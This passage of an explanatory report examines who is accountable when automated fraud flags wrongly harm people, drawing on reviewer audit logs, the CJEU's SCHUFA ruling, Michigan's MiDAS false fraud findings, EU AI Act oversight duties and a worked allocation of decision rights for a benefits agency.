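| Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The flag, its score, the threshold and the version of the monitor | Whether the monitor or its settings were at fault |
| Who set the threshold and approved the staffing | Who controlled the workload |
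| The reviewer's name and powers | Whether she could dismiss the flag or only pass it on |
| How many flags she had that day and how long she spent on this one | Whether she had enough time |
| Which documents she opened | Whether she saw the words "per week" |
| Her reason, in her own words | Whether she made a judgement or copied the alert |

Some of this is surveillance of the reviewer, and a manager could misuse it to demand faster work. The agency should therefore use it to investigate errors and plan staffing, and let reviewers see their own records.

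The records also need protection from alteration. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose a log to which systems can only add entries, with each entry mathematically linked to the one before, so that later changes would be detectable. Their design is untested too. Many of the 44 studies reviewed by Nirujan and colleagues propose or prototype audit logs and similar tools, but fewer evaluate them in realistic use. Organisations can also have trouble simply retrieving records. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a survey in which half of organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business day.

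### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a similar division of roles in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong.

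SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which facts it had used or how much weight each carried, because it considered these trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data-protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

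The question matters because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, restricts such decisions. It applies when three conditions hold together:

1. There is a decision.
2. Automated processing alone produced it.
3. It has legal effects on a person or affects them to a similarly significant degree.

The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and a computer had calculated this one from personal data. On the third condition, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, producing it itself counted as an automated decision.

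Under a narrower reading, only the lender's refusal would have counted as a decision. OQ could not then have demanded that SCHUFA explain the logic behind the score, and the lender would generally have been unable to explain it either, because it did not have the information.

Producing such a score is therefore prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person must at least be able to give her own view, contest the result and get a human to intervene. OQ did not win her whole case at the CJEU, which left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid authorisation.

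#### Applying the ruling to flags

Suppose the vendor runs the fraud monitor on its own servers and sends each flag to the agency. If the agency suspends nearly everyone who is flagged, the vendor's flag may itself be the decision, even though an agency employee clicks "approve" each time. In that case, the vendor could not claim that only its customers decide. The same might be true of a fraud score that one bank sells to others, or a school's flag that an exam board always follows.

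The ruling may not reach as far as this suggests. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about what banks did with it. In the example with 120 flags a day, hurried reviewers approve at most 30. They follow the monitor in at most a quarter of cases, not in almost all of them, so the flag might not count as a decision, although ten tenants a day still wrongly lose their rent. Those tenants would have to challenge the agency's decision instead.

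A high approval rate isn't conclusive either, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly every flag from a very accurate monitor. The agency can measure how much its reviewers rely on the flag by giving some of them the documents without the flag and comparing their decisions.

Flags on AI agents usually fall outside the rule because they evaluate software rather than a person. A flag that leads only to a request for another document may not affect anyone significantly. If one organisation both produces and uses the flag, rather than one company supplying it to another, a court might treat it as a preparatory step before a real human decision. Police forces in the EU follow a separate data-protection law when they investigate crimes, so the ruling does not settle what officers may do with a company's report. British courts may consider the ruling but do not have to follow it, and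 the UK rewrote its own version of Article 22 in 2025.

### MiDAS: automated accusations in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency let its software make final decisions. In 2011 the agency began developing the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) with private contractors, to handle as much of the claims process as possible without staff. Between October 2013 and August 2015 the system issued fraud findings, which could lead to demands for repayment, interest and penalties.

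The system followed fixed decision rules. According to the federal appeals court in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023), a claimant could receive a fraud finding for failing to return a questionnaire or for choosing certain multiple-choice answers. A missing form is weak evidence of fraud, since the person may have moved house or never received it. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the system failed to track intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

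Another rule spread a person's wages evenly over a quarter. Suppose a woman earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks. Averaging gives her $600 in every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the 6,872 reversals made by May of that year to this practice. The US Department of Labor later disallowed it.

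#### How often the findings were wrong

The error rates quoted for MiDAS describe different groups of cases. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor's finding that fraud was upheld in only 8% of appeals. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases and that 93% of those the state had reviewed by then were wrong. The most complete figures come from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers 62,784 cases where people had not appealed.

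| Cases | Share of fraud findings that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Appeals, according to the state auditor | 92% |
| The part that the state had reviewed by December 2016 | 93% |
| 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone | 85% |
| 22,589 cases that the computer started and an investigator also handled | 44% |

The first figure may be too high for the system as a whole, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. The last two figures imply about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases in the final review.

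Human review seems to have helped, but the investigators may have received different kinds of cases, which could explain some of the improvement. A 44% error rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud, so adding human review was not enough to make the process fair.

After reviewing its own work, the agency reported that in most reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. "Wrong" therefore means that the accusation of fraud was wrong, and the person may still not have been owed the whole benefit. This account fits poorly with the agency's earlier statement that 72% of reversals came from averaged wages, although the May figures covered only some of the cases.

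#### How the appeals failed

On 3 December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman, who had collected unemployment benefits for about six months, that he had misled it and owed $19,910 (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022). He appealed on time, and the hearing office sent his case back to the agency. In June 2015, while the dispute was still open, the agency took his tax refund. On 30 September, almost ten months after the accusation, it declared its findings void, and it later returned his money.

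Another claimant, Teddy Broe, did not appeal for about nine months because, he said, the agency's messages had not reached him. By then he faced more than $8,000 in penalties and interest. Open Minds reports that inadequate notice had kept others from appealing in time too. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the auditor wanted the agency to explain better why it was accusing people.

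#### The claims and the payments

Bauserman and others sued the agency for taking their property without fair notice or a hearing. In 2022 the state's supreme court held that people can sue Michigan for damages when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. The ruling allowed the claim to go ahead but awarded no money. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022), the vote was 4–3, and about 40,000 workers could sue as a result. Two of the dissenting judges argued that only the legislature may create such claims. The state settled later that year for a sum usually given as $20 million.

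A separate federal lawsuit, *Cahoo*, targeted agency staff and two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, that had helped develop and introduce MiDAS. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed some defendants and claims early on. The claims that state staff had denied people a fair process survived an appeal in 2019, and the parties later dropped the claims of unequal treatment and unlawful seizure against all defendants. It is unclear whether the contractors ever paid anything.

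Most of the known cost fell on the people accused and then on the public. The state seized claimants' wages and tax refunds, then paid some of the money back. It had returned $5.4 million by December 2016, and in August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency also awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace the system.

The money from penalties may have made the problem easier to ignore. Michigan Public reports that the fund receiving penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. This does not prove that anyone tolerated false accusations for the money, but an agency should not be able to treat wrongful penalties as income.

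### The EU AI Act's duties on oversight

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim essential benefits. A fraud monitor that leads to suspended rent payments would probably qualify as high-risk, but one that only watches a coding agent probably would not.

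Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit the risk. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely.

Besides giving oversight to qualified people with authority and support, the deployer has to do the following under Article 26:

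- follow the provider's instructions
- make sure that the input data are relevant and representative, as far as the deployer controls them
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period
- tell workers before using a system on them at work, and tell people when a system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

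These duties come close to Kasneci and Kasneci's tests, but neither article sets a minimum time for a review. An agency could give a reviewer training and a stop button but still send her a flag every two minutes. To check whether oversight is real, a regulator should therefore ask for workload figures and the results of planted test cases as well as training certificates.

Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough. Bauserman waited almost ten months for the agency to withdraw its accusation, and Broe first appealed after nine. An agency that makes accusations should keep the records until the time for appeals and lawsuits has passed.

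The duties in both articles were due to apply to listed uses such as benefits from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed this to 2 December 2027. Until then, a person wrongly flagged in the EU has to rely mainly on data-protection law, national administrative law and ordinary claims for damages.

The AI Act does not give that person a right to compensation. Article 82 of the GDPR does, for material or non-material damage caused by a breach of that regulation, but a careful organisation can make a wrong decision without breaching it. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. But it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would probably not help a tenant whose only loss was a month's rent.

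### A worked allocation for one flag

The benefits agency can fill much of this gap with its own rules. The table allocates the decisions on the tenant's flag.

| Decision | Who holds the decision right | What they must record |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold and the number of reviewers | Head of the fraud team | The expected number of wrong flags, the test results and any refused request for staff |
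| Dismiss the flag or question the tenant | Duty reviewer | The documents opened, the time spent, the day's workload and a reason |
| Suspend the payment | Service manager | Evidence beyond the flag, the tenant's reply and the date for another review |
| Decide an appeal | Appeals officer outside the fraud team | The evidence considered, the result and the reasons |
| Compensate the tenant and search for similar errors | Head of payments | The sum, the cause and the other cases checked |

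If the reviewer misses the words "per week", she still cannot suspend the payment. The agency writes to the tenant within two working days, setting out the two figures side by side and enclosing a copy of the landlord's letter. The notice tells the tenant that an automated system raised the concern, names the official handling it, and gives her 14 days to reply by telephone, by post or online. Her rent payments continue in the meantime.

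A tenant who sees 650 beside 150 will probably spot the mistake at once and resolve it with one call. A notice that mentions only "irregularities" would leave her guessing what was wrong.

Advance notice gives a fraudster two more weeks of payments and time to hide evidence. The agency can copy its records before sending the notice, and can try to recover the money, which is £300 for two weeks' rent at £650 a month. If there is strong evidence of organised fraud, the service manager could suspend a payment sooner, with written reasons and a review within three working days.

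If the tenant does not answer, the agency should try a second channel before it suspends anything, and should never treat silence as proof of fraud. MiDAS handled both contacting people and interpreting their silence badly.

Suppose the service manager nevertheless suspends the payment. The tenant's appeal goes to an officer who had no part in the decision and reads the documents before looking at the flag. The officer should decide within five working days, and the agency may not collect any alleged debt until then. The tenant can bring new evidence and speak to the officer in person. If she loses, she can go to an independent tribunal, because an agency that is the only reviewer of its decisions may repeat a mistake.

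If she wins after 30 days without rent, the agency pays her a total of £840, made up of the missing £650, her landlord's £40 late fee and £5 for each day of delay. She does not have to prove whose fault it was. She can still claim more for a serious loss such as an eviction. The agency also removes the flag from her file and sends a cancellation to everyone who received the flag, including her landlord if the agency contacted him.

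Automatic payment could tempt the agency to deny its mistakes, so the appeals officer decides whether there was an error and the head of payments only pays. The cost should come out of the fraud team's budget. Nine avoidable suspensions a day cost £1,710, at £190 each excluding the rent itself. Doubling the review time for 120 flags would take ten more hours a day, or about two more reviewers, who would probably cost much less than that. After the tenant gets her £840, the head of payments can also recover money from the vendor if it failed to disclose that the monitor ignores rent periods.

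Finally, the head of payments searches for every other tenant whose landlord quoted a weekly rent. Michigan had resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, while the later review overturned about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. If the benefits agency corrected only the cases of tenants who complained, it could leave most of its errors in place.
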